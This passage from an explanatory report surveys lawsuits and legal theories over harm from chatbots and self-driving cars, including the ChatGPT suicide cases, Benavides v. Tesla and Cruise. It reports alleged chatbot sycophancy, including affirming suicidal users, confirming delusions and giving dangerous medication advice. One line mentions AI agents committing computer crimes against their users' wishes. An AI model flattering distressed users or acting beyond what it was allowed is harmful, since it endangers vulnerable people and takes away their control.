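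- *Google as an accomplice.* This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim that Twitter helped the terrorist group ISIS, because Twitter offered ISIS only what it offered everybody. Google, by contrast, had fitted its services to one customer's needs.

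Goldman fears that the court's reasoning about components could make a developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build with its model, and that developers would then offer only their own finished products. Goldman may be reading too much into a ruling that depended on an unusually close relationship. Goldman also notes that Google might have produced evidence that someone had dealt with the early concerns.

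Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and in July 2025 denied a request for an early appeal of the ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no higher court reviewed the ruling, so other judges need not follow it.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

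The largest group of chatbot cases concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first in August 2025, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News, they allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with homework to acting as a "suicide coach" that affirmed Adam's despair and helped him plan his death.

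The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability and two are for negligence, with one of each over ChatGPT's design and one of each over missing warnings. A fifth is under California's law against unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim, for what the family lost, and a survival action, for what Adam could have claimed had he lived. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims will fail, but the negligence claims could still proceed because people who provide services also owe reasonable care.

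Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four by families of people who had died and three by users over their own injuries. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to manage these cases together with *Raine*, arguing that all eight involved the same product and mostly the same design choices. They said ChatGPT remembered intimate details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy, flattered users by agreeing with them, and prompted them to keep talking.

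OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California granted it on 3 February 2026 and added four newer cases, bringing the total to twelve. Under coordination, each plaintiff keeps a separate case, but one judge handles the questions the cases share. The court also halted all further challenges to the complaints until a judge took over, which caused a delay.

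By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed one of the newest. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself.

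In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", a defence against the strict liability claims. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI also denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Misuse is a common defence in product cases, but it is weaker when the maker could foresee the misuse, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal teenagers. On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

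### When a user harms somebody else

Someone attacked by a chatbot's user has a harder case than the user's own family does, because the user's crime comes between the chatbot and the injury. The crime makes it harder to establish that the developer owed the victim a duty and that the chatbot caused the injury.

People generally have no duty to control what another adult does, except in certain special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Courts have not recognised such a relationship between a chatbot company and its users, so plaintiffs either ask courts to create one or argue, as Garcia did, that the company itself created the danger by releasing the product.

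A deliberate crime by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, in which case lawyers call the crime a superseding cause. The crime does not break the link if it was foreseeable, especially if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may therefore have to pay when an intruder attacks a tenant.

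In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". That case is now one of the coordinated cases. About three weeks after the bank sued, Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. Both suits rest on much the same conversations, but only Adams's estate has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone other than the user.

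OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, saying the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision concerns which courts may hear the dispute and leaves open whether OpenAI is responsible for either death.

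Two groups of suits over mass shootings differ in what OpenAI allegedly knew. The first group is over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow of a man killed in the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

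The second group arose from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families filed seven suits in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The families must still persuade a court that knowing about a danger creates a duty to report it. They also make a claim about ChatGPT's design, alleging that it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help.

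If liability depended only on what a company knew, a developer could lower its expected liability by looking less closely for violent plans, unless courts also treated a failure to look as careless. The company in the Tumbler Ridge cases faces a stronger claim because it had a system for detecting such plans. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot never commit any, so under a broad duty to report, the police would receive many reports about them.

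Courts can also act before anyone is hurt. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give the man's chat logs to her lawyers. Such an order requires little of the company, but afterward the company can hardly claim that it was unaware of the danger.

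### Bad advice, false statements and suits by states

Newer suits concern wrong or dangerous advice. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

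In a third case, a teenager died after taking kratom, Xanax and alcohol together. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*, the parents say earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while a later one, GPT-4o, gave more direct guidance. This difference could be very important at trial, because an older version that sometimes refused such questions is evidence that a reasonable alternative design was feasible.

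Older law on written advice is less favorable to these plaintiffs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The epilepsy case differs because ChatGPT allegedly produced a schedule for one patient, as a doctor would, rather than giving every reader the same text.

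OpenAI won a case about false information in May 2025, when a Georgia court gave judgment for it without a trial. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors and on ChatGPT's disclaimers, which the court thought would stop any reasonable person from taking the output as fact. A warning that answers may be wrong could also help defendants in the medical cases, but it would be a weak defense against a claim that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal child.

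States have begun to sue as well. Florida was the first, suing OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and its attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into the company (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states filed suits on one day in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not.

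These suits cover more kinds of harm than the private ones. They emphasise suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but also mention poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes against their user's wishes. A state suing over deception has to show that a company misled the public, but it usually doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person. This makes the suits useful against harms that individuals cannot sue over, although most of these claims are not torts and any penalty would normally go to the state.

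### How far the cases have got

None of these cases has produced a jury verdict.

| Case | Harm alleged | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Death of a user | Ruling on the complaint, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 |
| Walters | False statements about a person | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, May 2025 |
| Coordinated San Francisco cases | Deaths and psychological injuries | Order grouping the cases, February 2026 |
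| Soelberg's estate | Deaths of a user and his mother | Refusal to dismiss or pause, April 2026 |
| Florida State University | Death in a shooting | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Tumbler Ridge | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | Complaints, April 2026 |
| Florida and eight other states | Deception and danger to users | Complaints, June and October 2026 |

Only the Georgia court in this table decided a case on its evidence, and it ruled for the company. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* stresses that most rulings that treat digital products as products merely allow plaintiffs to pursue their claims. Social media cases have gone further, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction.

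A company's expected liability can still be high without a verdict. Once a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the company has to hand over internal documents, pay lawyers and experts, and face the chance of a large award and bad publicity. Many defendants prefer to settle, as Character Technologies and Google did. Settlements compensate families and give companies a reason to avoid the next case, but when the terms are secret, other developers can't tell how much they would have to pay for a similar death. Settlements also leave the legal questions undecided, so later plaintiffs have to argue them again.

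### Why these harms can be proved

Most of the private suits concern a named victim who died or has a diagnosed injury. Courts recognise these losses, which are often large enough to justify suing. The lawyers in San Francisco expect terabytes of data and many expert witnesses. That would be too much for most single claims, but 33 plaintiffs with similar complaints can share much of the work.

Plaintiffs who blame a company for a change in a person's mind usually lack evidence that a stored conversation provides, including which product was used, when each message was sent and its exact words. Mathias Habib's father could say that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Sewell Setzer's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had blamed social media. Without the saved messages, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, might never have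 known which company to sue.

A transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but not what the user would have done if the chatbot had refused to continue or suggested calling a crisis line. The plaintiff must show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented the death, and expert witnesses will disagree about that. Suicide usually has several causes, and many of these users were already in distress. Messages sent just before a death make the connection more plausible, as they do in *Garcia*, but a delusion that grew over many months is harder to trace to any one feature of the product.

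Plaintiffs also have unequal access to evidence. A family with the user's phone can often read the conversations before deciding whether to sue. A person attacked by a user usually can't, and may need a court order like the one in the stalking case. Companies hold other evidence, such as safety tests and records of flagged accounts, that plaintiffs normally see only after their claims survive a motion to dismiss.

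### What the line between design and content leaves out

Conway's distinction lets courts deal with dangerous features of an app without making authors and publishers strictly liable for ideas. A complaint about an age check is clearly about design, because the check is part of the app whatever its characters talk about. A complaint about a single false sentence about a person concerns content. Most worries about chatbots fall somewhere between the two.

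Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's training choices affect how strong the tendency is, so it looks like design. But it shows only in the words the model produces, and a court would have to read those words and decide that the model should have disagreed. Goldman thinks the whole distinction fails for this reason, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment may prevent courts from demanding some of the proposed fixes, including age checks. The objection to age checks weakened somewhat a month after the *Garcia* ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, although it did not consider chatbots.

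Plaintiffs also face a technical difficulty, because no engineer wrote a line of code that produced the harmful answer. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff therefore has to fault something broader, such as the training, the filters around the model or the decision to release it, and show that changing it would have prevented that answer. Comparing versions, as in the overdose case, may be the most practical way to show this.

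Tort liability most clearly leaves out ordinary mistakes in what a chatbot writes. If ChatGPT gives someone poor tax advice, the complaint is about information, the loss is purely economic, and the company has warned that answers may be wrong. A negligence claim avoids the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, but the economic loss and the warning remain obstacles. The states' suits mention tax advice, while the private suits almost all involve death, bodily injury or serious psychological harm.

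Even a clear design defect may lead to no payment if it causes no physical injury. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, the plaintiffs complained about the design of an online gambling platform, but a federal court in New York dismissed their addiction claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that New York law requires physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, a chatbot built to be addictive could take up years of users' time without its maker owing them product liability damages.

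The distinction may also affect which precautions companies choose. Plaintiffs do best when they can name a missing feature, so developers have a strong reason to add age checks, parental controls and referrals to crisis lines. Character Technologies and OpenAI both added protections for minors after the suits began. These features can prevent deaths, but a developer can add all of them without changing how readily its model agrees with a deluded adult. Successful claims over sycophancy would give developers a reason to change the model itself, so they would be more likely to reduce harms that nobody has sued over.

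Autonomous agents fit the distinction least well. An agent that breaks into a computer system causes harm by acting, so its developer would have trouble defending the break-in as speech. But the victim may never have used the product, may not know which agent was responsible, and may have suffered no loss beyond the cost of cleaning up. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

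## What do self-driving car cases show about the harms liability handles best?

Plaintiffs in road crash cases avoid most of the obstacles that plaintiffs face in chatbot cases. The injury is physical, its time and place are known, and the car records its speed, steering and braking. Almost every US state makes car owners buy liability insurance, so there is usually some money to pay a claim. California requires the driverless taxi company Waymo to carry a $5 million policy, according to DK Law, a firm that represents injured people. If liability gives AI developers good incentives for any kind of harm, it should do so for road crashes.

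Whom an injured person can blame depends on how much of the driving the car does. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale, which means it steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and drive themselves within a set area, with nobody at the wheel.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The two-lane road was mostly unlit and ended at a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, whose two occupants had got out to look at the sky. The Tahoe struck them, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon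 Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car's data showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake, although Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective. The plaintiffs alleged three flaws.

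- *Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads.* The owner's manual told drivers to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a country road. General Motors already confined its own system to suitable roads.
- *The car checked for hands rather than eyes.* It judged attention by the force on the steering wheel, and it detected McGee's hands there during the last 20 seconds. A camera might have noticed that he was looking at the floor. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on.
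- *The car did not act on what it detected.* It neither warned McGee about the obstacles nor braked for them.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". When Tesla surveyed 675 drivers in Germany, 47 thought the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

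Tesla's best argument was about causation. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Bloom left causation to the jury. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that she also let the jury consider punitive damages, because it could reasonably find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

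In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) lists each plaintiff's damages before the reduction for McGee's fault.

| Damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
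| Tesla's 33% share | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, from Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.57 million |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site. Ignoring legal costs and the possibility of a smaller award, that choice made financial sense only if Tesla put the chance of such a verdict below one in four. Companies respond to the liability they expect, and even a company with many similar cases can misjudge it.

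Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have backed Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest. Florida generally limits them to three times compensatory damages. Bloom started from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups start from Tesla's share of that amount, which allows only $127.71 million. They also want the court to remove the punitive award. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot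 case, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. If the Eleventh Circuit removes the punitive damages but leaves the rest of the verdict alone, Tesla will owe $42.57 million, less than the settlement it refused.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla denied having some of the crash data, which an outside expert later retrieved. Bloom later sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. A family with less money or less persistent lawyers might have gone to trial without that evidence.

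### The Cruise accident

Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car toward the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Press reports put the pedestrian's settlement with Cruise at $8 million to $12 million. The company's other losses were far larger. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to update their software, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted filing a false report and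 paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over poor internet connections but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed Cruise's poor leadership and hostile attitude toward regulators.

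Most of Cruise's losses came from regulators' decisions and the collapse of trust in the company. If rival companies became more careful after the accident, fear of losing a permit explains it at least as well as fear of a lawsuit. Researchers who use self-driving cars to study tort liability have to separate its effect from the effect of permit decisions.

### Newer claims against Waymo and Tesla

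A driverless taxi has no driver to take two thirds of the blame. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers in Advocate Magazine, advises pleading several theories of liability at once and judging negligence by how the system behaved. *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles*, by the injury lawyer Sweat (2026), explains that from July 2026 police in California can cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives plaintiffs official evidence of fault.

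Other people can still contribute to a crash. A cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, alleges that a Waymo taxi pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger then opened a door into her path. Waymo advertises a "Safe Exit" system to warn passengers about approaching cyclists, according to the news report *Waymo robotaxi stopped illegally, passenger opened door and severely injured cyclist*. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), Hanki sues for negligence, strict product liability, intentional battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The safeguard helps her product claim because Waymo would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an accident it had built a system to prevent.

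Another Waymo taxi hit a child who came out from behind a stopped vehicle. Waymo reports that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact and that, according to its model, a careful human driver would have hit the child at about 14. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching note, treats this as evidence that could persuade a jury that Waymo was not negligent. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14, so the slower impact is much less dangerous for the child. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and a plaintiff's expert could question whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

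The amount paid in these disputes rarely becomes public. DK Law knows of no published settlement sum for any Waymo case. In September 2026, less than two months before trial, Tesla settled on undisclosed terms with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck blocking a California highway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) notes that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

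Crashes linked to Autopilot also vary in their facts. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A claim against Tesla for that death would be much weaker than the one in *Benavides*.

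### Who should pay when software drives

If the car in *Benavides* had been driving itself, with McGee as a passenger, Tesla might have owed all $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it. Shifting liability from drivers to makers also changes what a court has to judge. A jury can compare McGee with a careful driver, but to judge software it may have to decide whether engineers should have written or trained it differently. It would do so after hearing experts on both sides and seeing the one crash in which the software failed.

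*A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld, 2017) proposes judging a self-driving car's design by the whole fleet's record instead of a single crash. One system drives every car of a given model, so its record across millions of test miles shows how safe the design is. If that record is good enough and the maker has told buyers about the remaining risk, the design is not defective merely because a car crashed. The maker would still be strictly liable for malfunctions such as programming errors, and usually for hacking. This would make liability more predictable. But victims of crashes within the expected rate would have to rely on insurance, and the maker would gain little in court from making its cars safer than the standard requires.

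In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose that manufacturers pay for every bodily injury arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, whether or not the vehicle was defective. The scheme would begin once these vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles. It resembles workers' compensation, in which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and workers give up the right to sue. Victims would be paid sooner and more reliably, but awards for pain and suffering would be limited. Manufacturers would have a reason to prevent even crashes for which no court would find anyone at fault.

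Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that having each side of a crash compensate the other gives both too little incentive to prevent it. Suppose two automated cars collide, causing a loss of $60,000 to the first car's owner and $40,000 to the second's. If each side pays for the other's loss, the first bears $40,000 and the second $60,000, though either could have prevented the entire $100,000 loss by staying off the road. Shavell would have each side bear its own loss and pay the state for the other's, so that both face the full $100,000. People would insure against their own losses. The plan departs furthest from the idea that a wrongdoer owes the person wronged. Because victims would gain nothing by suing, the state would need another way to learn of crashes, which is easier with automated cars because they record them.

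Britain has already moved much of the responsibility from drivers to insurers and companies. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and may then seek the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving system drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.

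### Lives saved earn the maker no credit

Under all these rules, the maker pays for some or all of the harm its cars cause but receives nothing for the harm they prevent. The people a safer car spares from harm cannot be identified, and even if they could be, they would owe the maker nothing.

Suppose that people in a region drive 10 billion miles a year and 120 of them die in crashes, which is close to the US average. An automated fleet could drive the same miles with 40 deaths. If each death counts as a $10 million harm, the fleet's maker pays the full $10 million for every death. Human drivers and their insurers pay an average of only $200,000 per death, because many states require very little insurance and most drivers have few other assets that a court could take.

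| | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 120 | 40 |
| Harm per mile | 12 cents | 4 cents |
| Liability per mile | 0.24 cents | 4 cents |

Each automated mile causes 8 cents less harm but carries 3.76 cents more liability. Unless the fleet saves that much elsewhere, such as on drivers' time, it will cost more to run than the cars it would replace. A maker might then delay the service or limit it to a few cities, and up to 80 people a year who could have lived would die.

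Liability discourages the safer car in this example because it charges the more dangerous one too little, so the example doesn't show that $10 million is too much for the maker to pay. If human drivers also paid for all the harm they do, the automated fleet would have an advantage of 8 cents a mile and wouldn't need a reward for the lives it saves. Lawmakers could raise the amount of insurance that drivers must carry, or lower the maker's bill as Geistfeld's standard would. Lowering the bill would make it easier to launch the fleet but would weaken the maker's reason to cut deaths from 40 to 30.

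The Chamber of Commerce and its allies apply a similar argument to *Benavides*. They say the plaintiffs only faulted Tesla for leaving out road limits, driver cameras and more sensitive braking because the car had Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance. They add that braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind. People hurt by such false alarms could sue, even though the same braking would protect others without their knowing it.

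That argument depends on the evidence that the feature saves lives. Federal safety regulators found that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention", and the jury heard that Tesla knew of McGee's repeated misuse. Driver assistance may prevent crashes when people supervise it but cause them when people trust it too much. A verdict that pushes makers to monitor drivers better could therefore save lives on balance, even if it delays some features.

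### Whether buyers and insurers make up the difference

A maker can earn money from safety even without pressure from the courts. Passengers prefer safer taxis, and a fleet with fewer crashes has fewer claims and repairs to pay for. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found in 2024 that Waymo's cars had produced two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. In January 2026 another insurer, Lemonade, said it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on.

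This answers part of the objection. In the example, a rival automated fleet with 80 deaths a year would pay 8 cents a mile, so the safer maker has a 4-cent-a-mile advantage over it. Its advantage over human drivers is much smaller, because their premiums reflect what insurers pay out rather than the harm drivers do. An insurer that pays $200,000 for a death saves only $200,000 when somebody prevents it. Buyers also care more about their own safety than about the safety of pedestrians, who have no say in which car is bought.

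### When a whole fleet fails at once

Insurers set these prices largely from past crashes, which works well when crashes are independent. For example, one driver falling asleep doesn't make other drivers fall asleep. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the taxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Shared software also has the advantage that one update can correct every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

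A bad update or a hack could be much worse. Suppose the fleet with 40 deaths a year also has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a failure that kills 4,000 people. That adds an expected 20 deaths a year, bringing the expected total to 60. But there is about a 95% chance of ten years without such a failure, so the record would most likely show 40. The fleet would look three times as safe as human drivers when it was only twice as safe. An insurer relying on that record would undercharge by a third, and the maker would save nothing on its premium by preventing the failure. Geistfeld's test data would have the same gap, although his rule would make the maker strictly liable for a programming error afterwards. At $10 million a death, damages for such a failure would be $40 billion, more than many makers could pay.

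Smaller failures of this kind may lead to no tort payment. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stalled at junctions across the city. Many people lost time, but being stuck in traffic is not usually an injury under tort law.

Owners have also struggled to recover for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued, saying they had paid too much for cars that were open to attack. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022 because they had not produced evidence of any financial loss. An owner injured in such an attack would have had a much stronger claim.

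Tesla buyers met a different obstacle in October 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order that let thousands of Californians sue together. They alleged that Tesla had misled them about whether their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the court threw out the order because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the same statement. The court did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone. Each buyer can still sue alone, but many could win no more than the price of some software.

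## Why do harms spread over many people seldom lead to payment?

Diffuse harms are spread over so many people or institutions that each share is small or hard to prove. The total loss can be large, but in most cases no single victim has a claim worth bringing, or any claim at all. For example, few people go to court alone to recover the price of some software.

### Losses too small to sue over

A person's loss looks too small compared with the cost of challenging it, which Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls the threshold problem. It often comes with what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem: people may not notice that an AI system has harmed them, and those who do can seldom see enough of how it works to prove that it caused the harm.

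American law deals with small losses mainly through the class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2004 loan case that the realistic alternative to one suit for 17 million people was no suits, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If a million users each lose $20 by following a chatbot's bad advice, a class action puts $20 million at stake, and a lawyer working for a quarter of the award could earn $5 million.

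A court will usually allow a class action for damages only if the questions the class members share outweigh those that differ between them. This is hard to show with chatbots, because each user gets a different answer. One user may have followed poor tax advice, while another checked it with an accountant and lost nothing. A flaw that affects everyone in the same way, such as a billing error, suits a class action much better.

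The company's terms of use can also rule out a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required private arbitration and barred them from bringing claims jointly with other customers. California courts had refused to enforce many such terms, but the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the state's rule. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included both an arbitration clause and a class action ban.

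Clauses that require people to arbitrate separately can become expensive for the company that wrote them when thousands of people file claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, so it had to pay millions of dollars in filing fees before anyone decided whether the couriers were right. This tactic works only when lawyers can sign up thousands of people who know they have a complaint.

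### Financial loss without injury or damage

Even a very large loss may lead to no payment if it is a pure economic loss. The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). Workers at a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller of a chartered steamship, which kept the ship out of service for two more weeks. The US Supreme Court held that the charterers could not recover their lost profits from the dry dock, because the propeller belonged to the ship's owners.

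The California Supreme Court applied the same idea to a much bigger accident in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas well near Los Angeles started leaking in October 2015 and leaked for almost four months. Thousands of households moved away, and local businesses lost customers. Businesses within five miles of the well sued for lost income, but the court unanimously rejected their claim. It saw no principled way to decide which losses should count, since a shop six miles away or a supplier in another state might also have lost trade. In 2021 the gas company agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle other claims, mostly from residents who alleged illness or property damage.

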